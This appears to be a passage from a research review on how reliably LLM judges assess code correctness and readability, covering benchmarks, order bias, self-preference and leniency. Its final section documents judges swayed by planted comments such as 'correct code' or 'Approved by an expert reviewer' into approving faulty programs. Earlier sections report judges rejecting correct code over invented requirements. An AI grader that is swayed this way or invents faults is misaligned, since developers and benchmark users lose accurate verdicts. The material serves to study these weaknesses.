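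Tong and Zhang checked the yes-or-no verdicts against test results. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The simple prompt asks for a verdict without the separate analysis.

| Problems | Simple prompt, with reference | CodeJudge, with reference | Simple prompt, no reference | CodeJudge, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X (introductory) | 76.0 | 80.6 | 65.2 | 73.1 |
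| BigCodeBench (practical tasks with many libraries) | 65.8 | 74.6 | 41.7 | 54.6 |
| APPS (competition problems) | 52.7 | 68.3 | 40.3 | 57.0 |

The two-step method helped on all three sets, but without a reference it was not much better than guessing on the harder two. A reference solution lets the judge look for differences instead of working out the answer itself, but it can also mislead the judge. When Tong and Zhang compared CodeJudge's partial-credit scores with the developers' usefulness ratings, adding a reference lowered tau from 0.538 to 0.457. They suspect that the judge gave too much weight to harmless differences, as text-overlap measures do.

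Tong and Zhang examined 600 of CodeJudge's mistakes. In 53%, the judge got the code's logic wrong, and in 26% it got the task's requirements wrong. In the other 21%, it treated error handling as required when the task did not need it.

Later designs combine several ways of assessing correctness. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) introduced one, SWE-Judge, which gave more accurate scores than ICE-Score's method of asking the model directly.

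### Why researchers test judges on correctness first

Researchers can check a judge's verdicts on correctness by running the code against tests. Test results don't depend on anyone's taste, and thousands of them can be collected easily. Readability ratings can only be compared with the opinions of developers, who often disagree with one another. A judge that cannot determine what code does is also unlikely to assess accurately how hard it would be to change, though it might still identify a bad variable name.

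The benchmark used to score a judge also needs checking. Crupi and colleagues used CoderEval, which has 230 Java and 230 Python problems. In 59 of them, the reference solution failed the benchmark's tests, and in another 27, a function that did nothing or only returned a fixed value such as zero passed. They removed these problems, which left 184 in Java and 190 in Python. Without this step, a judge that correctly rejected an empty function would sometimes have been marked wrong.

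### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The pairs come from 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and cover three tasks:

- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** Models wrote several solutions to each problem. Jiang and colleagues ran the tests, then randomly paired a solution that passed with one that failed.
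- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** Models received a failed solution and its error message and tried to fix it. Each pair has a successful and an unsuccessful repair.
- **Test writing (840 pairs).** Models received a problem and a test input and predicted the correct output. Each pair has one test with the right output and one with a wrong output, for different inputs. For the duplicate-finding problem, a judge might have to choose between "3, 3, 5 should give 3" and "1, 2, 2 should give 1".

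They discarded problems where a model's answers were all correct or all incorrect. Seven models wrote the solutions for code generation, and three of them also wrote the answers for the other tasks.

The general-purpose judges had to write their own answer before comparing the two candidates and could not declare a tie. Every judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven judges.

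| Judge | Thinking model | Code generation | Code repair | Test writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
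| AceCodeRM-7B | No | 54.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 | 52.9 |

All 17 thinking models averaged higher than any of the other nine models. Size mattered less. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times as large and was trained specifically as a judge. Such training could even lower a model's average. RM-R1-32B, a thinking model trained further as a judge, averaged 62.6%, while the model it was built from averaged 67.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judge training includes too little code and focuses on general human preferences.

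They also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.9% on easy code-generation pairs and 62.2% on hard ones. But they defined a pair's difficulty by how many of the top judges got it right, so those judges were bound to do badly on the hard pairs.

#### The effect of order

Reversing the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better when the correct answer came first in code generation, but when it came second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

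Averaging accuracy over the two orders hides how much a judge's verdicts depend on order. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 66% when it comes second. Its reported accuracy is 73%, but its verdict must have changed on at least 14% of the pairs because the order changed. A benchmark that shows the judge each pair only once could favour whichever model's answers it usually puts in the better position.

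Errors also accumulate when a judge has to pick the best of several answers. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem and counted a judge as correct only if it preferred a correct solution to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 81.9% of the time for solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42.5% of the time for its own.

#### The author of the code

Judges were also less accurate on some models' code in ordinary pairs. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% accuracy on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on code by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges' relative performance also varied with the model that wrote the code. For example, QwQ-32B did comparatively well on Claude's code. Jiang and colleagues infer that judges may respond to style or formatting as well as correctness.

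Differences in difficulty probably explain much of the fall in average accuracy. A pair exists only if a model solved a problem on one attempt and failed on another. When the model is a strong programmer, those problems are hard and its mistakes may be subtle. If so, a judge will become less accurate as the models it grades improve, unless the judge improves too.

#### Separate scores and direct comparison

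Jiang and colleagues also had ten of the judges score each solution on its own, from 1 to 5, and then compared the scores within each pair. About half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B scored the correct solution higher in 46.1% of pairs, lower in 7.3%, and the same in the other 46.6%. Breaking the ties at random would make it right 69.4% of the time, compared with 76.9% when it saw both solutions together.

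They conclude that pairwise judging suits code better, partly because a solution is either correct or not. But the same reason also supports asking the judge directly whether each solution is correct, which they did not test. In practice, a reviewer often has only one solution and doesn't know whether it works. An accuracy of 82% on pairs with exactly one correct answer does not mean that a judge would be right about 82% of single solutions.

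#### Comments and explanations

A model's response usually contains more than code. Jiang and colleagues tested 12 judges on code generation and found that their average accuracy was 71.4% when they saw the full response, 70.3% when they saw the code with its comments, and 69.3% when they saw the code alone. Keeping the full response therefore added only about two points on average, and it did not help every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.6% with the full response and 82.0% with only the code and comments.

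An explanation may help by showing what the programmer was trying to do, which the judge can compare with the task, but the explanation may be wrong. The published version of Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that misleading comments and renamed variables could also affect verdicts.

### Judging single functions from CoderEval

Crupi and colleagues tested the harder format, in which the judge sees one function and decides whether it is correct. Eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions written for CoderEval problems, either by the same eight models or by human developers. Many of these problems depend on outside libraries, unlike typical contest problems. The judges saw the description and the function's signature (its name and inputs), but no reference solution.

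GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, yet its verdicts had little connection with the test results:

| Language | Correct functions approved | Incorrect functions approved | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 0.10 |

If half of a set of Python functions were correct, a function that GPT-4-turbo approved would have only a 57% chance of being correct (46 / (46 + 35)). Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts and found little difference between them. Compared with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning, CodeJudge's two-step method did slightly worse on Java and about the same on Python.

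The researchers examined a sample of each judge's mistakes. When judges approved incorrect code, the most common reason (37%) was that they missed a bug, such as a failure to check for an empty value when the description asked for it. In another 32% of these cases, they lacked information about the surrounding project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. When judges rejected correct code, the most common reason (33%) was that they hallucinated, criticising statements that were not in the function or complaining that a feature was missing when it was there. In another 19%, they misunderstood the code.

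Missing context was not the main problem, though. The results were similar for the 138 problems that needed nothing outside the standard language.

Judges were much better at finding bugs that the researchers had planted. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had approved, and used a tool to put a small bug in each. Each judge rejected at least 88% of the broken versions, partly because the judges tended to reject altered code even when it still worked. When the researchers rewrote the functions without changing their behaviour, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. Even so, GPT-4-turbo had approved half the incorrect Java functions, which suggests that planted bugs are easier to find than the mistakes models make when they write code. Tests with planted bugs may therefore overstate a judge's ability to find real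 ones.

### The bias coefficient

Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Crupi and colleagues measure this with a bias coefficient, the mean verdict minus the mean test outcome:

bias = (number approved − number that pass the tests) / number judged

Suppose a judge grades ten solutions, five of them correct, and approves eight. Its bias is (8 − 5) / 10, or +0.3. A positive value means the judge is too lenient overall, and a negative value means it is too strict.

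The coefficient does not measure accuracy. The judge in this example may have approved all five correct solutions and three incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 70%, or three correct solutions and all five incorrect ones, for 30%. A judge that got all ten wrong would have a bias of zero, because its five mistaken approvals would cancel its five mistaken rejections.

The judge's bias also depends on how good the programmer is. On Java, GPT-4-turbo approved 50% of incorrect functions and rejected 28% of correct ones. If these error rates were the same for every programmer, its bias would be +0.27 for one whose functions are correct 30% of the time (0.7 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.28) and −0.28 for one whose functions are always correct.

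This affects one of the study's main findings, that judges underrate human code. GPT-4-turbo's bias on Java was −0.47 for human-written functions and between +0.19 and +0.41 for the models' functions. But the human functions were the reference solutions, and Crupi and colleagues had removed any that failed the tests. Since all the remaining ones were correct, the bias could not have been positive.

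There is still some sign of a real difference. The human-written code is all correct, so a bias of −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo approved 53% of it, compared with 72% of all correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. The gap may also arise because the human solutions cover every problem, including those too hard for any model, while correct model-written solutions come mostly from easier problems. Comparing correct human and model solutions to the same problems would separate these explanations.

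### Judges that grade their own code

Crupi and colleagues found little evidence that judges favour their own code. Of the five most reliable judges, only GPT-4-turbo gave its own functions significantly higher verdicts than other models' functions, and the effect size was negligible.

However, that test didn't adjust the verdicts for correctness, and a model that wrote better code would deserve higher verdicts. The bias coefficient does adjust for correctness, although imperfectly. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, it was +0.41 for GPT-4-turbo's own Java functions, +0.35 for GPT-3.5's and at most +0.30 for the other models'. If GPT-4-turbo was also one of the better programmers, the coefficient for its own code should have been lower than average, so these figures suggest some leniency towards its own work. It may have rated code in its own style more highly, or missed errors that it had also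 missed when writing the code.

A newer model gave no clear sign of favoring its own code. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged the quality of code by three models, including itself, and its own code came last. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only 54 attempts and most of each score came from automatic measurements. GPT-5.2's code might also have scored even lower with a different judge.

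### Overcorrection

GPT-4-turbo approved too much incorrect Java code, but judges can also reject code that meets its requirements. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) call this overcorrection. They gave five models a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 short programming tasks and asked whether each solution met the requirement.

They used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a fix as well if the answer was no. Each cell in the table gives the error rates on HumanEval for the three prompts in that order.

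| Judge | Correct code rejected (%) | Buggy code accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2, 58.5, 73.2 | 2.4, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2, 34.1, 36.0 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6, 23.2, 34.1 | 8.5, 7.3, 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9, 31.1, 48.8 | 6.7, 14.6, 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3, 86.6, 84.1 | 17.1, 6.7, 6.1 |

Asking for an explanation and a fix, rather than a verdict alone, made every judge reject more correct solutions and accept fewer buggy ones. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 86% to 63% on equal numbers of correct and buggy solutions. The drop would be larger in a project where most code is already correct.

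Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge could not use the explanation to reach its verdict. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict the evidence that reasoning helps judges. The request to explain and repair the code may have affected the verdict by suggesting that something was wrong. A judge that analyses the code before deciding, as in CodeJudge, could behave differently.

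The judges' reasons were often vague. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would cause a failure. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Some of the other complaints may have been fair, because a short description can have more than one reasonable reading and a solution can pass the tests without satisfying every reading.

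Judges often misdiagnosed the bug even when they were right to reject the code. When they rejected buggy HumanEval solutions, their explanations identified the right type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer who relied on the explanation could try to fix the wrong problem.

Jin and Chen reduced overcorrection by running the judge's proposed fix. Their system changes the verdict to "correct" if the original program passes the tests and the fix either fails them or is unnecessary because it passes and behaves the same way. This cut the average rate at which judges rejected correct HumanEval code from 54.8% to 16.3%, though most judges also accepted slightly more buggy code. But the system uses the benchmark's own tests, which are also the basis of the answer key. Where good tests exist, they can usually show whether code is correct without a judge. The method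 would be more useful if it also worked with only the extra tests that a model generates.

The strictness here is compatible with the leniency on CoderEval because Jin and Chen's buggy solutions were short functions with known or planted defects, which judges spot relatively easily. A judge's error rates therefore depend on the code and the prompt, so benchmark designers need to measure them on the kind of code the judge will grade.

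### Judges based on models from 2026

The accuracy figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are out of date. Even the best judge in the 2025 version of CodeJudgeBench is now an old model, and newer ones can solve many more contest problems. Since judges in that benchmark begin by writing their own answer, newer models are probably more accurate on its pairs. The order effect may also be smaller for them, because the most accurate judge was the least sensitive to order.

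However, judges are still unreliable on larger projects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied agents that worked through long series of changes to 140 real Python projects. Current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished implementation was correct, and they accepted or rejected work almost regardless of whether it was correct.

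This is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% on CodeJudgeBench, but the task was harder. The judge saw one implementation instead of two, and the code belonged to a large project. Agents had also usually tested their work before submitting it, so the remaining mistakes were ones their tests had missed. The 53% figure probably does not apply to short, self-contained functions.

The agents could not reliably tell whether their code was right, but being told that it had failed helped somewhat. After each failed change, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of 20-change series that ended with all tests passing rose from 51% to 59%. The failure messages were based on hidden tests, which a judge that is right 53% of the time could not replace.

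Recent judges can do much better when the goal is to reproduce human ratings. In *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for web programming, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.93 to 0.96 on a sample of 200. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.76 to 0.81, but cost $1.02 per sample instead of $4.66. The Opus correlations are good evidence that it can rank web pages roughly correctly, but they do not show how often it would approve a page that doesn't work.

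## Do LLM judges rate readability and style as developers do?

LLM judges' ratings of readability and style only partly match developers' ratings. The best current judges nearly always detect when someone has deliberately made code harder to read, but they agree only moderately with developers about which ordinary programs are more readable. They also tend to rate longer explanations more highly than developers do.

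An LLM judge's ratings of readability and style are harder to check than its verdicts on correctness, because researchers can only compare them with noisy human ratings. Sergeyuk and colleagues noted that one person's ratings in the older datasets have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average. A judge that reaches 0.5 therefore predicts the average rating about as well as one typical rater does.

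### CoReEval

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, CoReEval, which is built from 656 code snippets that people had already rated from 1 to 5. The snippets come from the Buse–Weimer and Scalabrino datasets and from Jonathan Dorn's dataset, which covers Java, Python and CUDA (a language for programming graphics chips). The judges were four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and six models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

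Each judge gave a score from 0 to 20 and a short reason for it. The prompts cast the judge as either a student or a senior engineer, and listed either general criteria or six specific ones. They used four formats: a plain request, a request with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a discussion among three imaginary experts. Several randomness settings and repeated runs brought the total to more than 1.4 million evaluations.

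With the general criteria, the judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and 0.00 in CUDA. Scalabrino's older readability tool, which works only on Java, reached 0.31. Its lead was smaller on rank correlation, where it scored 0.27 and the judges 0.25. The tool also had an advantage because some of the Java code came from the dataset that Scalabrino's team had collected to develop it.

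The near-zero result in Python may be partly because people rated less than 2% of the snippets unreadable, which left the judges few large differences to detect. That explanation doesn't apply to CUDA, where people rated 31% of the snippets unreadable and 16% readable.

A bigger limitation is that each correlation combines all ten models, most of them small, so one good judge among nine poor ones would barely change it.

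The judges were also more lenient than people. They rated 65% of all snippets readable, while people rated 44% readable. For CUDA snippets, the figures were 49% and 16%. The correlations do not reflect this leniency.

### Newer judges and older formulas

In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) gave CoReEval's best plain prompt to a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and averaged three scores for each program. They compared the model with two formulas. A 2011 formula by Daryl Posnett and colleagues uses only the number of lines, the Halstead volume and the variety of symbols in the code. Wang and Barr's own formula, BTTF, combines 11 measurements.

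Five of BTTF's measurements use a small language model to gauge how unexpected a piece of code is. If the model gives a variable name a probability of p, the name's surprisal is −log₂ p. A name with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10. Names that do not fit the surrounding code tend to have higher surprisal.

The table shows rank correlations with human ratings.

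| Source of ratings | Code | GPT-6.1 Sol | Posnett's formula | BTTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buse–Weimer | 100 Java fragments | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Scalabrino | 200 Java methods | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Dorn | 360 snippets in three languages | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Schnappinger | 304 Java classes | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| JetBrains | 119 Java programs by ChatGPT | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Wang and Barr | 17 Java programs | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
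| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol did hardly better than Posnett's three-input formula, but this result depends heavily on the Buse–Weimer fragments. Without them, GPT-6.1 Sol would average 0.60, BTTF 0.62 and Posnett's formula 0.48. BTTF also had an advantage, because Wang and Barr chose its measurements using all six sets of ratings and fitted it to human scores, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol had no such training.

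About 120 people rated every Buse–Weimer fragment, so the average ratings are very reliable, and noise in them cannot explain the 0.21. In one fragment, three statements call several functions with unexplained values such as `false, false`, and the last statement is 116 characters long. People gave the fragment an average of 2.6 out of 5, one of the lowest scores. GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out the short variable name, the unexplained values and the long line, but still gave it 18 out of 20.

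On the Scalabrino and Dorn datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as one typical human rater. But the Dorn result does not show that the model can rank Python programs. People rated CUDA far lower than Python, so a judge could get a positive correlation just by giving CUDA lower scores.

In *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post from the software company Earendil, Sebastian (2026) calls asking a model for a score from 1 to 10 "basically equivalent to a random number generator". Sebastian gives no data for this and admits to some exaggeration. The comparison is fair for CoReEval's results in Python, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol's.

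### Deliberately worsened code

The strongest evidence in favour of judges comes from a second experiment by Wang and Barr. They took 100 Java and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects and made 13 separate changes to each, such as removing comments, shortening names, adding code that never runs, or writing ordinary numbers in hexadecimal. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the worsened version a lower score in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. Its lowest rate was 75%, for rewritten expressions in Java.

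Nobody rated the altered code, so the experiment relies on the assumption that every change made it less readable. That is reasonable for most of the changes. Wang and Barr point out that many of them were obvious, and that any drop in the judge's score counted as correct. Ranking two different programs is harder, because the judge may have to weigh bad names in one against a long function in the other.

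An earlier experiment by Simões and Venson (2025), *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, shows which changes affect judges' scores most. They took 12 classes from Java's own code and made three altered sets: one without comments, one with variables and methods renamed after vegetables and spices, and one with "code smells" fixed. Code smells are signs of poor design, reported here by the static analyser SonarQube. Nine models scored every version ten times, from 0 to 100.

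The new names had by far the largest effect. They lowered scores in about nine out of ten combinations of model and class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut every class's score by 20% to 78%. Removing the comments lowered the score in just over a third of combinations and occasionally raised it.

Fixing the code smells had no clear effect, with 16 scores rising and 14 falling. Three classes had no smells to fix, and seven of their 27 scores (26%) changed even though their code didn't. Among the classes that Simões and Venson altered, 28% of scores changed. GPT-4o mini gave one unaltered class the same score ten times in the first round, then a score 12% lower ten times in the later round. A judge can therefore be consistent within a round without being stable over time. OpenAI may have updated the model between rounds.

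Simões and Venson collected no new human ratings and used the scores from Scalabrino's tool as the correct answers. Switching to vegetable names barely changed the tool's scores for most classes, because the names are dictionary words and recur throughout the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated ten of the 12 renamed classes unreadable, and the comparison counted those ratings as wrong, though most developers would probably agree with Claude's ratings. The experiment shows that LLM judges respond to the meaning of names, which Scalabrino's tool largely misses, but it cannot show whether the judges' scores fell by the right amount.

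### Longer explanations

Developers also reveal their preferences when they choose between two suggestions during their work. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) collected about 500 such choices each for automatic code completion, requested edits and chat, then asked 13 judges to predict them.

The best LLM judges agreed with the original developer's choice 68% of the time for completions, 56% for edits and 67% for chat, compared with 50% for guessing. Even these figures exclude every pair on which the judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped. The majority choice of human annotators matched the developer's 83%, 67% and 70% of the time in the same three settings. The annotators' figures come from only 30 examples per setting, so each could be off by 13 points or more.

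To find out why judges and developers differed, Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of criteria, such as error handling and clarity. A language model marked which suggestion in each pair did better on each criterion. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much weight the developers and each judge gave to every criterion:

probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …))

Here s is 1 if suggestion B does better on a criterion, −1 if A does and 0 if they are equal, and w is the criterion's weight. Suppose the weight for a longer explanation is 0.5 for a judge and −0.5 for developers. If two suggestions differ only in the length of their explanations, the judge will choose the one with the longer explanation 62% of the time and developers will choose it 38% of the time.

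In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones. Developers gave more weight than the judges to whether an answer fitted the details of their problem. For completions and edits, the judges gave too little weight to clear, explicit code.

Mittal and colleagues observed this correlation in real conversations and did not vary explanation length on its own, so answers with long explanations may have differed in other ways. The preference may also depend on the task. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about codebases, a panel of LLM judges agreed with a human panel on 88.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.73). The judges gave lower scores than people did to short, medium and long answers. Their scores tended to rise slightly relative to the human scores as answers got longer, but length explained only about 3% of the variation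 in the difference.

### Matching the range of opinion

A judge can also resemble human raters overall and still be wrong about individual programs. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in comments, modularity, computational complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B".

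Of the five models tested on this task, GPT-5 mini came closest to the experts' overall mix of strong and slight preferences. But its ratings of individual pairs differed from the experts' mean by 1.85 points on average, the second-largest distance of the five. A judge can match the overall mix without predicting the ratings of individual pairs, since randomly shuffling the experts' ratings among the pairs would reproduce the mix perfectly. But some distance from the mean is unavoidable, because a judge whose ratings vary as much as a single expert's will often be far from the average of three experts.

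Mokhova and colleagues also asked models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs, one fitting each description. The two choices matched only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 50% expected by chance. A judge's stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to the code it will choose.

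### Labels written by a model

Human ratings are expensive, so some datasets use a model's ratings instead. An early example is *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), by Martin Weyssow and colleagues. They took 10,000 programming instructions and collected four answers to each from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 then scored the answers on five preferences: instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and style. The resulting rankings served as training data.

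After training on these labels, a model with 7 billion parameters beat models with 34 billion on the project's own benchmark. But LLM judges also graded that benchmark, so the smaller model may partly have learned to write code that such judges rate highly. It also improved on HumanEval+, which is independent of those judges but measures only correctness.

A judge's agreement with a model's labels is weak evidence that it agrees with people. Suppose the labels have a correlation of 0.25 with developers' ratings, as the judges' scores did for Java in CoReEval, and a new judge has a correlation of 0.9 with the labels. The new judge's correlation with the developers could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.65. If the model that wrote the labels favors long explanations, a judge trained on them will probably learn to favor them too, which will raise its score on the dataset. Detecting this problem would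 require a sample of new human ratings.

### Criteria, examples and context

Narrow criteria may help human raters agree. Crupi and colleagues gave people guidelines for rating summaries of code, and agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.56 for how well the Python summaries read to 0.81 for whether the Java ones covered the right content. Agreement was only 0.14 in Sergeyuk and colleagues' survey, which simply asked whether code was readable, though that survey rated code rather than summaries. More consistent human labels would make it easier to tell a good LLM judge from a bad one.

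In CoReEval, giving the judges six criteria specific to the type of code hardly changed their average error across all the code. The error fell from 0.88 to 0.83 points on the five-point scale for Java unit tests and rose from 0.97 to 1.01 for other Java code. The criteria changed the judges' explanations much more. For ordinary Java code, the share of explanations that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%. An explanation that covers the right topics is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

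Including rated programs in the prompt as calibration examples has not helped so far. In CoReEval, prompts with examples had the largest average error of the four formats, 1.08 points, while the plain request had the smallest, 0.89. In Mokhova and colleagues' study, two examples raised GPT-5 mini's consistency only from 25% to 29% and lowered Claude's to 18%. Vitale and colleagues showed GPT-4o three of a developer's own ratings, and it did no better than an older tool. They suggest first training a model on many developers' ratings, so that it has a general idea of readability before it learns one person's taste.

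Repository context could matter more, because the clarity of a name or structure often depends on a team's conventions. Mittal and colleagues gave their judges the surrounding file with each completion or edit, and the judges still undervalued clarity. None of these studies compared the same judge's ratings of the same code with and without the rest of the repository, so the benefit of that context is unknown.

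## What biases change an LLM judge's score for the same code?

An LLM judge can change its verdict on a program because of a comment, a variable name, a label in the prompt or the order of the answers, even when the program's behavior is unchanged. In one experiment, adding the comment "correct code" to Python programs nearly doubled the share that one judge approved. Most of the evidence comes from old or small models, so the size of these effects in the best current judges is unknown.

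### How to measure a bias

Researchers take a program, change one feature that does not affect its behaviour, and compare the judge's verdicts before and after. They summarise the result with the mean score shift, which is the average change in the score, and the flip rate, which is the share of programs whose verdict changes, for example from "reject" to "accept".

Suppose a judge scores five programs from 1 to 5 and accepts any that gets at least 4. The first is the duplicate-finding function `f`. A researcher adds the line `# Approved by an expert reviewer` to each program and asks for new scores:

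| Program | Score before | Score after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f` | 3 | 4 | Reject, then accept |
| Program 2 | 2 | 3 | Reject both times |
| Program 3 | 4 | 4 | Accept both times |
| Program 4 | 4 | 3 | Accept, then reject |
| Program 5 | 3 | 5 | Reject, then accept |

The mean score shift is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 2) / 5, or +0.6, and the flip rate is 60%. But the number of accepted programs only rises from two to three, because program 4 went from accepted to rejected. A change in the approval rate can therefore understate how many verdicts changed.

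Judges also sometimes change their verdict on identical code. The researcher should therefore run the judge twice on the original programs, and subtract the verdict changes between those two runs from the changes seen after an edit.

Whether a feature of the code is irrelevant depends on what the judge is scoring. Replacing good variable names with nonsense should lower a readability score but not change a correctness verdict.

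### Comments, names and unused functions

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how six changes of this kind affect verdicts about correctness. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each problem. They removed the existing comments from all 2,000 programs. Six judges saw the task and one program at a time, without tests or a reference solution, and reasoned step by step before deciding whether the program was correct.

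The table shows how often four of the judges approved the Python programs, and how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from that rate. The first figure in each cell is for correct programs and the second is for incorrect ones.

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (approval rate, %) | 84.7, 36.9 | 79.7, 36.5 | 64.2, 19.3 | 49.0, 16.5 |
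| Comment "correct code" | +7.5, +12.1 | +8.4, +11.7 | +18.6, +15.4 | +34.3, +25.4 |
| Comment crediting an expert | −0.1, +2.3 | +1.6, +3.3 | −1.0, −0.6 | −2.8, 0.0 |
| Comment crediting a beginner | −5.1, −7.9 | −3.7, −4.3 | −11.0, −6.1 | +0.5, −1.4 |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | −24.2, −19.4 | −10.9, −13.0 | −15.5, −4.8 | −24.5, −9.5 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | +2.6, +7.7 | +4.6, +11.7 | +8.8, +11.7 | +1.0, +1.6 |
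| One extra function that never runs | −7.0, −4.1 | +1.9, +6.7 | −3.5, +0.5 | −4.6, +0.7 |

Two changes had much larger effects than the rest. Across all six judges and five programming languages, the average absolute change in accuracy was about 16 points for the comment "correct code" and 15.3 for the misleading descriptions, compared with 5.6 for the beginner comment, 4.3 for the random names and 3.1 for the extra function. The programming language made little difference.

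The judges' written reasoning suggests that the two comments with the largest effect influence them differently. In one example, the judge repeated a comment's false description of the code in its analysis and used it to justify rejecting a correct program. In another, with a "correct code" comment, the judge analyzed a faulty program soundly but approved it anyway.

Moon and colleagues also list claims of expertise among the changes that raise approval, because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted that way in more than 75% of cases. But the average shift was only about 1.7 points, or three or four programs out of 200, and the other judges showed no consistent direction. The small effect is surprising because the expert comments also promised correctness, as in "A master of programming created this solution, ensuring definitive correctness." If two plain words have nearly ten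 times the effect of that sentence, the exact wording matters a great deal, and testing one phrase is a poor way to measure a whole category of bias.

#### Longer names and longer programs

Moon and colleagues tested whether the length of the random names mattered by using names of 1 to 48 letters in the Python programs, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. One-letter names lowered approval, but names of two or more letters raised it, and longer ones raised it further. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge takes long names as a sign of sophistication.

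Another explanation is that nonsense names make bugs harder to find, and a judge that finds no bug approves the program. This would explain why the names raised approval of incorrect programs more than correct ones. It would also fit the experiment by Simões and Venson, in which judges gave lower quality scores to code with meaningless names, because a judge might recognise that code is hard to read and still miss the bug in it.

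Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect on LLM judges, but adding several did. Adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's approval rate from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for incorrect ones. It also made the correct programs about six times as long, so the increase could be due to apparent complexity, length, or both.

#### Larger judges and judges that write tests

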